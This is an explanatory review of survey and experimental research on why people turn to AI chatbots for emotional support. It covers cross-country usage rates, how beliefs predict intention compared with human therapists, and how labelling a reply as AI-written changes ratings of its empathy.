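### Comparing countries

In the seven-country survey, the share of respondents who had used AI for emotional support ranged from 20.2% in France to 59.0% in Britain. It was 49.0% in Spain, 31.5% in the United States, 29.2% in Italy, 24.6% in Germany and 20.8% in the Netherlands.

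These percentages are poor estimates of national rates. Amat-Lefort and colleagues had between 184 and 200 users in every country, but the number of non-users varied from 128 in Britain to 750 in France. This suggests the recruiters were aiming for a fixed number of users, so the percentages depend heavily on how they found the non-users. The British and American samples were also younger, better educated and higher in social status than the others. The American figure is three times Pew's, and the British figure is well above those from other British surveys.

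British and American users trusted chatbots more, saw more benefits in them and were more willing to keep using them than users in continental Europe. The gap remained after Amat-Lefort and colleagues adjusted for age, social status, religion and other characteristics. Dutch users were the most sceptical. The researchers suggest that chatbots may work better in English. Another possible explanation is that people in some countries are more willing to tick "strongly agree". Only users rated chatbots, so the results don't show what the general public in each country thinks.

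Country also mattered less than the headline contrast suggests, accounting for only 4% to 6% of the variation in ratings that remained after the adjustments. Two users from the same country could therefore easily disagree more than a typical Briton and a typical German. In all seven countries combined, users rated round-the-clock availability highest (4.26 out of 5), followed by low cost (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of judgement (4.10).

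According to Ipsos BVA, 63% of young people in Germany, 62% in Ireland, 54% in Sweden and 48% in France had used AI for personal matters, so use does not divide neatly between English-speaking countries and others. The figures seem to include anyone who had asked for advice about stress, low mood, conflicts or problems with people close to them, and this broad definition helps to explain why they are so high.

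Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) presents French results as results for all four countries surveyed. It reports that nearly half of young Europeans had discussed personal matters with a chatbot, and that 51% of the 3,800 respondents found it easy to talk to one about their problems, but both figures are for the 1,000 French respondents only. Across the four samples combined, about 56% had discussed personal matters with a chatbot. In each of the other three countries, 56% or 57% found AI easy to talk to.

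In the French sample as a whole, AI came third for being easy to talk to, behind friends (68%) and parents (61%) but ahead of psychologists (37%). Among those whose scores on a screening questionnaire suggested an anxiety disorder, AI came first at 58%, followed by friends at 55% and parents at 36%.

### From willingness to use

The most widely reported international figure is that 61% of people would be happy to use AI as a counsellor. It comes from *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Bournemouth University of survey answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries. Neuroscience News' *Why Millions Are Turning to ChatGPT for Mental Health*, which carries the university's announcement, puts the share of people comfortable with ChatGPT as a mental health counsellor at 61% globally and 41% in Britain.

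The survey asked only whether people agreed that they would use an AI service, such as a chatbot, "to talk through a minor mental health challenge". It did not mention counselling or ChatGPT, and the 61% includes people who only "somewhat" agreed. The interviews took place in July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the result is a poor guide to opinion in 2026. Agreement also varied widely around the average, from 33.0% in the least willing country to 85.9% in the most willing.

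The announcement similarly reports that three-quarters of people would use AI as a companion and friend, but respondents had considered an "AI generated companion" that would support them in "day-to-day tasks", which could easily describe a program that manages a calendar.

Support for AI therapy probably depends considerably on whether the problem is minor. In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, Chan and Tse (2026) had 69 Hong Kong pupils aged 13 to 17 try a chatbot and then write about whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Eighteen fully supported the idea, 28 opposed it, 16 would use one only for trivial matters, such as venting, and the rest were unsure or took no clear position. Support was therefore 26%, or 49% including the pupils who would use one only for trivial matters. The pupils were taking a course on AI that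 covered its ethical problems, which may have made them more cautious than their classmates.

Bournemouth researchers suggest that long waits for mental health services explain why 41% of British adults would use AI. Waiting may well motivate some people, but it can't explain why willingness in Britain was 20 points below the international average. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that trust in institutions, social norms and the way governments present AI may matter, but they did not test any of these explanations.

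Willingness poorly predicted which countries would later report the most use. Britain was among the less willing countries in 2023 but had the highest rate of use in the seven-country survey in 2025. France was low on both measures. Britain's higher ranking in 2025 is partly due to its unusual sample, and people everywhere had had two more years to get used to chatbots. The proper test would be to ask people what they would do and then follow them to see what they did, but no survey described here did this.

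In the 35-country study, women were less willing than men to talk to AI about a minor mental health problem (an estimated 64% against 71%). But in the American and Israeli surveys, women and girls used chatbots more than men and boys did. Women may be more cautious about AI in principle but still more inclined to look for emotional support when they need it.

Distress shows a similar mismatch. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that moving from fairly low to fairly high anxiety raised willingness by only 5.5 percentage points. The strongest predictor was trust in online information, with a difference of 20 points between people with fairly low and fairly high trust. (The paper describes the coding of its trust scale inconsistently, so this second result needs some caution.)

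Actual use varies much more with distress. The French research institute CRÉDOC asked people about five complaints, including insomnia, nervousness and depression. Only 6% of those with none used "relational AI", compared with 17% of those with four or five. In the French youth survey, 68% of those with a suspected anxiety disorder had used AI for personal matters, which implies a rate of about 40% among the others. Someone who feels well may answer a hypothetical question mostly from their opinion of technology, but care more about who is available to talk when they can't sleep at night.

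## How do people weigh a chatbot against a human therapist?

Most people expect a therapist to help them more and a chatbot to be easier to reach. It is less clear which of these expectations draws people to chatbots. When asked why they use one, most users mention availability and many mention cost. But people who intend to use a chatbot differ from those who don't mainly in believing that it can comfort them.

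In the most detailed comparison, by Park and colleagues, students and adults rated therapists and chatbots on the same benefits and drawbacks, then stated how strongly they intended to use each.

### The Health Belief Model

The questions follow the Health Belief Model, a framework for explaining why people do or don't act to protect their health. Researchers developed it for preventive measures such as vaccination and screening, and later applied it to therapy and health apps.

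The health belief model has six parts, which can be illustrated by a man who has slept badly for a month. According to the model, he is more likely to see a therapist if he thinks he could be depressed (perceived susceptibility) and that he could lose his job because of it (perceived severity). He is also more likely to go if he expects therapy to help (perceived benefits), thinks this outweighs the price or embarrassment (perceived barriers), and feels able to find a therapist and keep attending (self-efficacy). A remark from a friend may then prompt him to book an appointment (a cue to action).

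Park and colleagues measured only benefits and barriers, so their results don't show how much the choice depends on how ill people feel or how confident they are of finding help. But they extended the model to cover two sources of help together, whereas earlier studies usually asked about one at a time. People choosing between two sources may compare them, so a rise in the price of therapy could make a chatbot more attractive to someone whose opinion of chatbots hasn't changed.

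The survey covered seven benefits: emotional support, learning to cope, help with relationships, education (clear information), personalisation, accessibility and affordability. It also covered five barriers: worries about privacy, doubts about reliability, stigma (embarrassment about seeking help), a preference for turning to family or friends, and not knowing enough about mental health or the help available. For each of the twelve, respondents rated their agreement with three statements, once for chatbots and once for therapists, and the researchers averaged each set of three ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

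They measured intention with one statement per source, which said that the respondent intended to use it "to support my mental health regularly". A single statement is less reliable than an average of three, since one misreading can change the whole score. Someone who would turn to ChatGPT only in a bad week could also honestly give a low answer, because the statement specifies regular use.

### Rating them side by side

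The table shows the average scores. For the five barriers, a higher score means a bigger worry or obstacle.

| Belief | Adults: chatbot | Adults: therapist | Students: chatbot | Students: therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 53 | 75 | 45 | 73 |
| Learning to cope | 61 | 73 | 54 | 73 |
| Help with relationships | 51 | 72 | 39 | 72 |
| Education | 67 | 74 | 61 | 72 |
| Personalisation | 61 | 73 | 53 | 73 |
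| Accessibility | 83 | 53 | 83 | 50 |
| Affordability | 76 | 51 | 81 | 45 |
| Barrier: privacy | 66 | 57 | 71 | 52 |
| Barrier: reliability | 63 | 57 | 69 | 49 |
| Barrier: stigma | 29 | 49 | 38 | 47 |
| Barrier: prefers family or friends | 33 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Barrier: lack of knowledge | 41 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Intention to use | 37 | 59 | 26 | 56 |

Therapists scored higher on the first five benefits in both samples, and chatbots scored much higher on accessibility and affordability. Therapists' lead was smallest for education, which fits the common view of chatbots as a source of information.

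Everyone rated both sources, so Park and colleagues could use a paired t-test. This test averages the differences between each person's two scores, then divides that average by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance from one sample to another. A t-value beyond about ±2 is unlikely if there is no real difference. Among adults, stigma was 20.1 points lower for chatbots, with a t-value of −16.06. This implies a standard error of about 1.25 and a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 23 points for the difference.

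Park and colleagues report in their results section and table that adults worried more about privacy (by 8.6 points) and reliability (by 6.0) with chatbots than with therapists. The gaps were much larger among students (18.8 and 20.5). Stigma was lower for chatbots in both samples. In their abstract, they write that chatbots and therapists did not differ on any of these three measures, but this appears to be wrong. The smallest of the six t-values is 4.32, so the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

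Students and adults rated therapists' benefits similarly, except for affordability, but adults rated chatbots more highly. They rated a chatbot's help with relationships 12 points higher than students did, and its emotional support 8 points higher. About 62% of the students recruited studied computer science, and Park and colleagues warn that these students may have rated chatbots more favourably than other students would. If so, the gap between typical students and adults is even wider. But knowing how chatbots work could make computer science students more critical, and the study doesn't show which effect is stronger.

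The researchers call their adult sample nationally representative because they recruited it to match the American population on certain characteristics, though everyone in it came from an online panel. The sample's percentages for education, employment, income and AI use each add up to about 108 rather than 100, possibly because the researchers counted all 702 people they recruited but divided by the 651 whose answers they kept. That wouldn't affect the ratings in the table.

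### People who have tried both

Many people in such surveys are guessing about at least one of the two sources. Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, avoided this by finding people with experience of both. In July 2025, they surveyed 500 Australian adults, 118 of whom had discussed their mental health with AI. The 82 of these who had also seen a professional compared the two on 16 points, from 1 (strongly prefer AI) to 5 (strongly prefer a professional).

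The typical answer was 1 for cost and ease of access, and 4 for emotional support, accuracy and the handling of sensitive information. The preference for AI on cost was nearly unanimous, at −0.87 on a scale where −1 means everyone with a preference chose AI. Respondents also favoured professionals for feeling "understood and heard", though by a smaller margin (0.34). They had no clear preference on clarity and simplicity. These results closely match the ratings in the American study, so the general pattern doesn't depend on people being unfamiliar with one source or the other.

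Americans with mental health conditions rated chatbots more favorably. Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025) reports more results from the survey, mentioned earlier, of 499 AI users with ongoing conditions. Of those who used a chatbot for support, 87% had also had therapy with a human. When asked to compare the two, 36% found the chatbot more helpful, 39% found it equally helpful, and about a quarter preferred the therapist.

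The mix of participants may explain some of this. People whose therapy worked well are less likely to have an ongoing condition, so the survey probably overrepresented people whom therapy had disappointed. Those who had tried a chatbot once and disliked it may also not have counted themselves as users. In the broader 18-country survey by AXA and Ipsos, 45% were dissatisfied with the mental health advice they got from AI, according to Euronews.

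In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025), 89 psychiatric patients in Croatia and Bosnia put questions about their illness and medication to psychiatrists, pharmacists, ChatGPT and a Croatian chatbot. Psychiatrists' answers about the illness received the highest average rating, 4.67 out of 5. But the study took place in October 2023, when ChatGPT was much less capable, and all the patients were already taking medication under psychiatric care. American adults in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* also had more favourable attitudes to human professionals than to AI.

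### Finding the beliefs that matter

Average ratings don't show which beliefs affect people's choices, because people might all rate therapists higher on a quality that doesn't matter to them. Park and colleagues therefore used regression models to predict a person's intention from 24 beliefs, 12 about chatbots and 12 about therapists. Each belief has a coefficient, a number that sets its weight in the prediction.

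Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. This works poorly when beliefs overlap. People who find a chatbot comforting may also think its advice is personal, so weight can shift from one belief to the other with hardly any effect on the predictions. Replacing a few respondents could then change which belief looks more important. Ordinary regression also gives some weight to every belief, including those related to intention only by chance.

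LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", deals with this by adding a penalty for weight. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₂₄|)

where b₁ to b₂₄ are the coefficients, the vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ rises, the coefficients shrink, and any belief that doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify its penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero.

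When beliefs are unrelated to each other, LASSO moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 2 and ordinary regression gives three beliefs coefficients of 6, 3 and 1.5, LASSO changes them to 4, 1 and 0, so the third belief drops out. Because LASSO also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, it tends to understate the strength of the links it finds. The researchers first put all the ratings on a common scale, measured in standard deviations. Otherwise LASSO would shrink some beliefs' coefficients more than others merely because people's answers varied less.

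A belief may still survive by chance in a particular sample. Stability selection guards against this by running LASSO repeatedly on random subsets of the respondents and counting how often each belief keeps a nonzero coefficient. Park and colleagues treated a belief as a robust predictor if it survived in at least 80% of runs. A belief that survives every run consistently helps predict intention among these respondents, but it might not cause that intention. Resampling also cannot correct for the people an online panel leaves out.

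### Comfort predicts intention better than convenience

The table shows every belief that passed the 80% threshold for intention to use a chatbot. Each number is the change in intention, in points out of 100, that goes with a rating of the belief one standard deviation higher. A dash means the belief didn't pass in that sample.

| Belief | Adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give emotional support | +11.2 | +5.0 |
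| Chatbots give personalised help | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Chatbots help with relationships | – | +5.4 |
| Chatbots are affordable | – | −1.7 |
| Chatbots are unreliable | −4.3 | −5.3 |
| Prefers family or friends to a chatbot | – | +3.1 |
| Therapists give emotional support | – | −1.9 |
| Therapists are unreliable | – | +3.1 |
| Prefers family or friends to a therapist | +2.2 | – |
| Lacks the knowledge to use a therapist | +1.6 | +1.5 |

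Adults' intention to use a chatbot is linked most strongly, by far, to their belief in its emotional support. They gave chatbots an average of 53 for this, with a standard deviation of 28. If two adults agree about everything else in the survey, but one gives chatbots 53 for emotional support and the other gives them 81, the model predicts that the second will score about 11 points higher on intention, for example 48 instead of 37. That difference is half the average gap between adults' intention to use a therapist and their intention to use a chatbot.

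In practice, two such people would rarely agree about everything else. The one who finds chatbots more comforting would probably also find them more personal. If that person rated them one standard deviation higher on both, the predicted gap would be nearly 16 points.

Accessibility didn't pass the threshold in either sample. Affordability passed only among students, where it had a small link in the unexpected direction. Education didn't pass either, even though more than three-quarters of each group called chatbots an informational resource. Someone may be willing to ask ChatGPT about the symptoms of depression without planning to rely on it regularly.

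Oddly, students who would rather turn to family or friends than to a chatbot were more interested in using one. Park and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that such students may be even more reluctant to see a therapist and may regard a chatbot as a casual alternative.

Finding therapists affordable was the strongest predictor of intending to see one, at 7.4 points among adults and 6.9 among students. Belief in therapists' emotional support came next among adults (6.5) and was also a predictor among students (3.4). The price of therapy varies greatly with a person's insurance and income, whereas almost anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free.

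In an earlier version of the paper, Park and colleagues reported that beliefs accounted for 52% of the variation in adults' intention to use a chatbot and 29% of the variation in their intention to see a therapist. For students, the figures were 42% and 28%. Intention to see a therapist may depend more on factors that weren't in the models, such as how unwell someone feels or whether they already have a therapist.

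The researchers asked everything at one time, so the models can't show whether people use a chatbot because they expect comfort from it, or expect comfort because they have used it and felt better. People also like their answers to be consistent, so those who have just agreed that a chatbot makes them feel supported may be reluctant to say that they don't intend to use it. The study also didn't follow anyone to see whether they acted on their intentions.

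### Do doubts about one source push people towards the other?

Park and colleagues argue that the choice has a "push-pull" dynamic, in which the drawbacks of one source push people toward the other. Several results fit this. Students who doubted therapists' reliability were more interested in chatbots (by 3.1 points). Students and adults who worried about chatbots' privacy were more interested in therapists (by 3.5 and 2.5 points, respectively), as were adults who felt they knew too little to use a chatbot for their mental health (by 3.3 points).

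These links are weaker than the main links between people's opinion of a source and their intention to use it, and they don't always appear. Among adults, doubts about therapists' reliability didn't predict interest in chatbots, though such doubts might seem the clearest reason to try something else.

Differences in how people answer questionnaires could produce the same pattern. Suppose two students both rate chatbots 70 for unreliability. The first also rates therapists 70 because she is wary of everything, while the second rates therapists 30. The second student's 70 reflects a specific distrust of chatbots, so he may well be less willing to use one than she is. Across many such students, the model would link doubts about therapists with interest in chatbots, even if those doubts had never led anyone to use one. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving some people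 a reason to doubt therapists and then measuring their interest in chatbots.

### Complements for students, substitutes for adults?

Park and colleagues also claim that students treat chatbots and therapists as complements, while adults treat them as substitutes. They again attribute this difference to students having counsellors on campus. The LASSO models don't directly test whether people treat the two as complements or substitutes, because they relate beliefs to intentions and don't relate the intention to use a chatbot to the intention to see a therapist.

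The earlier version of the paper did include such a test, which accounted for age, gender and previous experience with both sources. Adults who scored 10 points higher on intention to use a chatbot scored, on average, 1 point lower on intention to use a therapist. Among students, there was no clear link.

This only weakly supports the claim. The link among adults is very weak, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap (roughly −0.18 to −0.02 for adults and −0.06 to 0.10 for students). The difference between the groups is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The absence of a link among students is also what one would expect if they decided about each source separately, so it doesn't show that they treat the two as complements. If they were using chatbots to get more out of therapy, those keener on one should also be keener on the other.

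The test didn't adjust for how distressed people were, so distress could also have hidden substitution. People who feel worse may want more help from any source, which would make the two intentions rise together even if each person would drop the chatbot as soon as a therapist became available.

Franze and colleagues asked more directly what their 82 Australian participants would choose "in an ideal world", and 43 chose both, 22 a professional only and 16 AI only. One participant wanted AI for moments of crisis and a professional for long-term work. Fees and waiting lists alone can't easily explain why one in five chose only AI, since neither would be a concern in an ideal world. But all the participants had already used AI for their mental health, so the result can't be applied to adults in general.

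### Why users give different reasons

Surveys of users appear to contradict the American models. In the Sentio survey, 90% of people who used chatbots for support gave accessibility as a reason and 70% gave affordability. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) also found that availability was the top reason among 276 members of the public and 73 psychology students in Belgium who had used chatbots this way. Respondents could give several reasons.

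| Reason | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | 70% | 63% |
| Offers good support | 52% | 25% |
| Uses chatbots for everything | 38% | 29% |
| Easier than talking to a person | 38% | 47% |
| Free or cheaper than professional help | 33% | 19% |
| Anonymous | 26% | 33% |

People seeking health information give similar reasons. In a Gallup survey, about four in ten wanted help outside business hours and three in ten didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Speed was also the most common reason in KFF's *1 in 5 Who Use AI for Health Cite Affordability and Access* (2026). KFF later reported that only 19% of those users called the cost of seeing a provider a major reason, and 18% the lack of a regular provider. Much of the information sought concerns physical health, where people may need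 less comfort.

The two kinds of result are compatible, because a benefit that nearly everyone recognises can't distinguish users from non-users. Suppose 90 people in every 100 think chatbots are always available, and 30 of the 100 use one for support. If the belief is unrelated to use, 27 of the 30 users and 63 of the 70 non-users will hold it. A survey of users would then show that 90% value availability, as the Sentio survey did. But a model comparing users with non-users would show no difference, because 90% of non-users hold the belief too.

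Both American samples gave chatbots an average of 83 out of 100 for accessibility, which left enthusiasts little room to give higher scores than sceptics. Opinions of emotional support were more divided, with a standard deviation of 28 among adults, compared with 21 for accessibility. Accessibility ratings still varied enough for an effect to appear in the statistical models if small differences in perceived access mattered much.

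Availability still matters. If ChatGPT cost $143 a session and had a waiting list, far fewer people would confide in it, even among those who find it comforting. People may consider a chatbot only because it is cheap and easy to reach, but whether a particular person uses it also depends on how comforting and reliable they expect it to be.

The reasons non-users gave the Sentio researchers support this reading. Their main reasons for not using a chatbot for support included doubts about its effectiveness (41.6%) and a preference for human interaction (40.2%). These reasons closely resemble two of the three strongest predictors among American adults, emotional support and reliability.

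The Belgian results also fit, since the group that used chatbots more often was more likely to feel well supported. Most of the students rarely used chatbots for their mental health, while most of the public sample did so at least monthly. Students cited availability as a reason almost as often as the public did, but were less than half as likely to feel well supported. The groups also differed in other ways. The public sample was 45 years old on average and the students 20, and people who answered an open call for chatbot users were probably keener than students taking part for course credit.

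### Fear of being judged

The evidence that embarrassment draws people to chatbots is mixed. Respondents in the American study associated less stigma with chatbots than with therapists, but feeling stigma about therapy didn't predict interest in chatbots in either sample. But nearly half of the Belgian students found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person.

In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) examined shame among users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Two of the four researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. The team coded what 395 users had written about therapy for mentions of shame or stigma (74 people), difficulty getting access (69) and cost (96). They then compared these answers with ratings of how much Ash could help and records of how often people used it.

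Users who mentioned shame rated the chatbot Ash 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale than others did, but had no more sessions. Those who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions but didn't rate it clearly higher. Those who mentioned access problems rated it 0.31 points higher and had 64% more sessions. Cost may therefore affect how often people use Ash, while shame may affect how highly they rate it. Someone who can't afford therapy may return to Ash often because they have few alternatives, without thinking especially well of it.

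The link with shame appeared only among people who had already had therapy. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may be a safer place for them to be open, but the link may instead come from how the researchers asked about therapy. They asked people who had never seen a professional why not, while everyone else could add "any other thoughts" about their experience with professionals. People who brought up shame there may have been describing a therapist who made them feel judged, which would make a preference for Ash unsurprising. Shame also accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

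For some people, fear of judgement is the main problem. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 survey of 159 people, most of them reached through the researchers' university and its contacts, and interviews with 17. People with severe social anxiety were more willing to use a chatbot than those with mild symptoms. They valued support without judgement, while those with milder symptoms cared more about whether the chatbot was accurate. A survey of the general population could easily miss this difference, because the people for whom shame is decisive are too few to have much effect on the average.

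### Common worries that may not deter people

Americans had similar worries about AI in mental health care before chatbots became so widely used. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (2024), a survey of 500 adults, 49% thought AI could be beneficial, but respondents also worried about accuracy, misdiagnosis, confidentiality and losing their connection with a health professional. If AI contributed to a wrong diagnosis, 82% would hold the health professional responsible, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a diagnosis at home has no professional involved.

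People raise much the same points on social media as in questionnaires. Haensch (2025), in *It Listens Better Than My Therapist*, collected more than 10,000 comments on TikTok videos about using chatbots as therapists. She labelled several hundred by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest. Nearly 20% of the comments described personal use, and these were overwhelmingly positive. Commenters praised chatbots for their accessibility and emotional support, and complained about privacy, generic replies and the lack of professional oversight. Since Haensch found the videos by searching for phrases such as "AI therapist", her results reflect people already interested in the subject.

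For *Behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots in Saudi Arabia*, Alsalman, Almaqhawi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 533 adults online, 80% of them women. Of these, 55% doubted that a chatbot could match a human therapist, and 52% feared that it might handle their psychological data unsafely. Yet respondents' overall level of worry had no detectable link with their intention to use one. They were more interested if they thought chatbots were useful and easy to use, or felt that the people around them and society approved.

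The Saudi researchers state that higher scores mean more worry, but scored that way, the answers they list would average 13.3, not the published 10.68. The average is exactly 10.68 if the scoring was reversed, so that higher scores meant less worry. This doesn't alter the conclusion, because a link close to zero stays close to zero when its direction changes.

The Saudi result still seems to conflict with the American study, in which doubts about reliability did predict less interest in chatbots. The most likely reason is that the Saudi score combined worries about sharing feelings, data security, quality and over-reliance. If only doubts about quality put people off, mixing them with the other worries would weaken the link. The American models treated worries about privacy and reliability separately, and people who worried about a chatbot's privacy were no less inclined to use it.

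## Does knowing that a machine wrote the reply change how people judge it?

People rate therapists above chatbots in general, but they often prefer a chatbot's replies when they read them without knowing who wrote them. Telling them that a machine wrote a reply usually lowers its rating, though often not enough to put the human's reply ahead.

### Blind comparisons

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from ChatGPT with those of 13 professionals, most of them clinical psychologists. Both responded to 18 vignettes the researchers had written, each a short description of a couple in difficulty. The therapists knew they were competing with ChatGPT and voted on which of their colleagues' answers to enter, while the researchers picked the best of ChatGPT's. In March 2024, 830 American adults read one answer to each vignette, randomly either the therapist's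 or ChatGPT's, and guessed who had written it.

Readers recognised therapists' answers 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The results varied widely by vignette, with 77.8% of readers recognising the therapist in one and only 33.2% in another.

Readers also rated each answer on five statements, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, for a total score between 5 and 35. ChatGPT's answers averaged 27.7 and the therapists' averaged 26.1. Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference, of 1.63 standard deviations, but that figure seems far too high. Answers that readers believed came from a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they believed came from ChatGPT averaged 23.8. The gap between these two averages implies a standard deviation of at least 2.8 points, so the 1.6-point difference between ChatGPT's answers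 and the therapists' can't be much more than half a standard deviation.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found a bigger gap in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Their four experiments, with 556 participants, showed people pairs of replies to someone describing a good or bad experience. In the first, 54 people rated ChatGPT's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and human replies 3.50, although the researchers had kept only the five most compassionate of ten human writers. In the third, the human writers were trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Readers who did not know who wrote each reply still rated ChatGPT 0.83 points higher and preferred its reply 74% of the time.

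The crisis volunteers normally help callers by telephone, so written replies to a stranger's paragraph may not show them at their best. Readers also found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how ChatGPT compares with a crisis worker on a call.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review of written medical replies, found that AI generally matched or beat physicians on empathy in the eight studies that measured it. A meta-analysis of studies of short empathic messages, cited by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, estimated AI's average advantage at 0.55 standard deviations.

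### Why the machine's text wins

Length may be part of the answer. ChatGPT's replies to the couples were nearly twice as long as the therapists' and more positive in tone. When Hatch and colleagues scored the replies with language software instead of human readers, ChatGPT's scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on empathy. Adjusting for length and for the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech reduced the difference to 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. But they compared only 36 replies, too few to settle how much length matters.

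Language models also repeat a formula that people like. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) sorted the language of 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone said or validating their feelings. A single sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the models' replies in the sample used to find it, and 60–83% in a separate sample. People's replies varied more. Someone who writes to a chatbot every night might notice the formula, but a reader who sees only one such reply in an experiment can't.

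In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares a model trained on millions of consoling messages to the average of many people's guesses at the weight of a cow. The average beats most of the guessers because individual errors cancel out. The model may similarly avoid the clumsy remarks that any one person might make.

The reply people prefer would not necessarily help them more. A woman who has quarrelled with her husband may rate a long reply that takes her side above a short question about what she said to him, even if answering the question would do more for the marriage. In most of the blind comparisons, the raters were judging replies to other people's problems. Nobody followed clients through treatment to see whether better-rated replies led to better results, and in one trial with students, the more empathic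 chatbot did not reduce loneliness.

A reply may still help people who rate it poorly. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that some people avoid therapy that would benefit them because they dislike psychologists. Someone could likewise resent a chatbot's reply and still sleep better because of it.

### The same words under a different name

The couple-therapy study gives some indication of how much readers' beliefs about the author matter. These are the average total scores, out of 35, grouped by who wrote the answer and who the reader thought wrote it.

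| Actual author | Reader believed: therapist | Reader believed: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

Readers rated therapists' answers lowest when they thought ChatGPT had written them. But the readers were guessing, and some may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold. To measure how the belief itself affects ratings, researchers have to randomize what readers are told about who wrote each answer.

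Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people judge a reply differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that an AI was writing theirs and others that another participant was. People who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect also appeared with shorter and longer replies, different delays and other language models.

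With a newer model, people still gave lower ratings to replies they thought were written by AI. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a course project at Stanford, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among 272 people, the average rating was 9.2 out of 10 for replies they thought were human and 8.5 for those they thought were AI. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, a little larger than in the original study, but the sample was small enough that the two results are compatible.

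In both studies the penalty is under a tenth of the rating scale. In the couple-therapy study, ratings differed by about a fifth of the scale depending on who readers believed had written the answer, which suggests that much of that gap came from readers attributing answers they disliked to ChatGPT.

These experiments show that people judge a reply less favorably when it is labeled as AI, but they did not include human replies for comparison. In 2024, Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both the source and the label. They gave people a reply to a difficult situation of their own, written by either a person or Bing Chat and labeled truthfully or falsely. People felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when a reply was labeled as AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that with accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

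The bystanders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' own study judged ChatGPT more favorably. Accurately labeling who wrote each reply cut its lead over the crisis volunteers from 0.83 to 0.38 points, but the bystanders still chose its reply 62% of the time.

The label mattered even less in two experiments reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), which used advice to a friend facing a breakup. In the first, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and people's advice 3.58, and the label had no effect that met the researchers' strict standard of evidence. They suspected that the label was too easy to overlook, because they had to exclude 288 other participants who could not correctly recall their instructions. In the second experiment, with 500 people, every page repeated the label beside a picture of a person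 or a robot. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for quality and advice labelled as AI 3.60, regardless of who wrote it. The difference in scores between advice written by GPT-4 and advice written by people was about twice as large.

Festor and colleagues chose the 50 most human-sounding texts from each source, which may have made the AI label less jarring. Their participants also judged advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had just described something that had happened to them and may have cared more about whether anyone was listening.

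### Effort, distrust and shared feeling

People may rate a machine's reply lower simply because they distrust machines. If so, labelling a reply as machine-written should lower every rating, including ratings of how well it shows an understanding of the problem. People may instead think that a machine can't share a feeling, in which case the label should most lower the ratings of replies that claim to share one. Or they may value the effort and care that a person puts into a reply, and give lower ratings to any message written with little of either, even one from a friend.

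To test these accounts, psychologists divide empathy into understanding what someone feels (cognitive), sharing the feeling (affective or emotional), and wanting to help (motivational). Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and care, which general distrust can't easily explain. Zhao's replication found a similar pattern, with a clear penalty for sharing and wanting to help but not for understanding. However, the penalty for understanding narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be smaller rather than absent.

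In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08, as one would expect if people think machines can't feel. But it lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality by almost as much, even though advice can be good whether or not its author feels anything. People probably also have some general distrust of AI.

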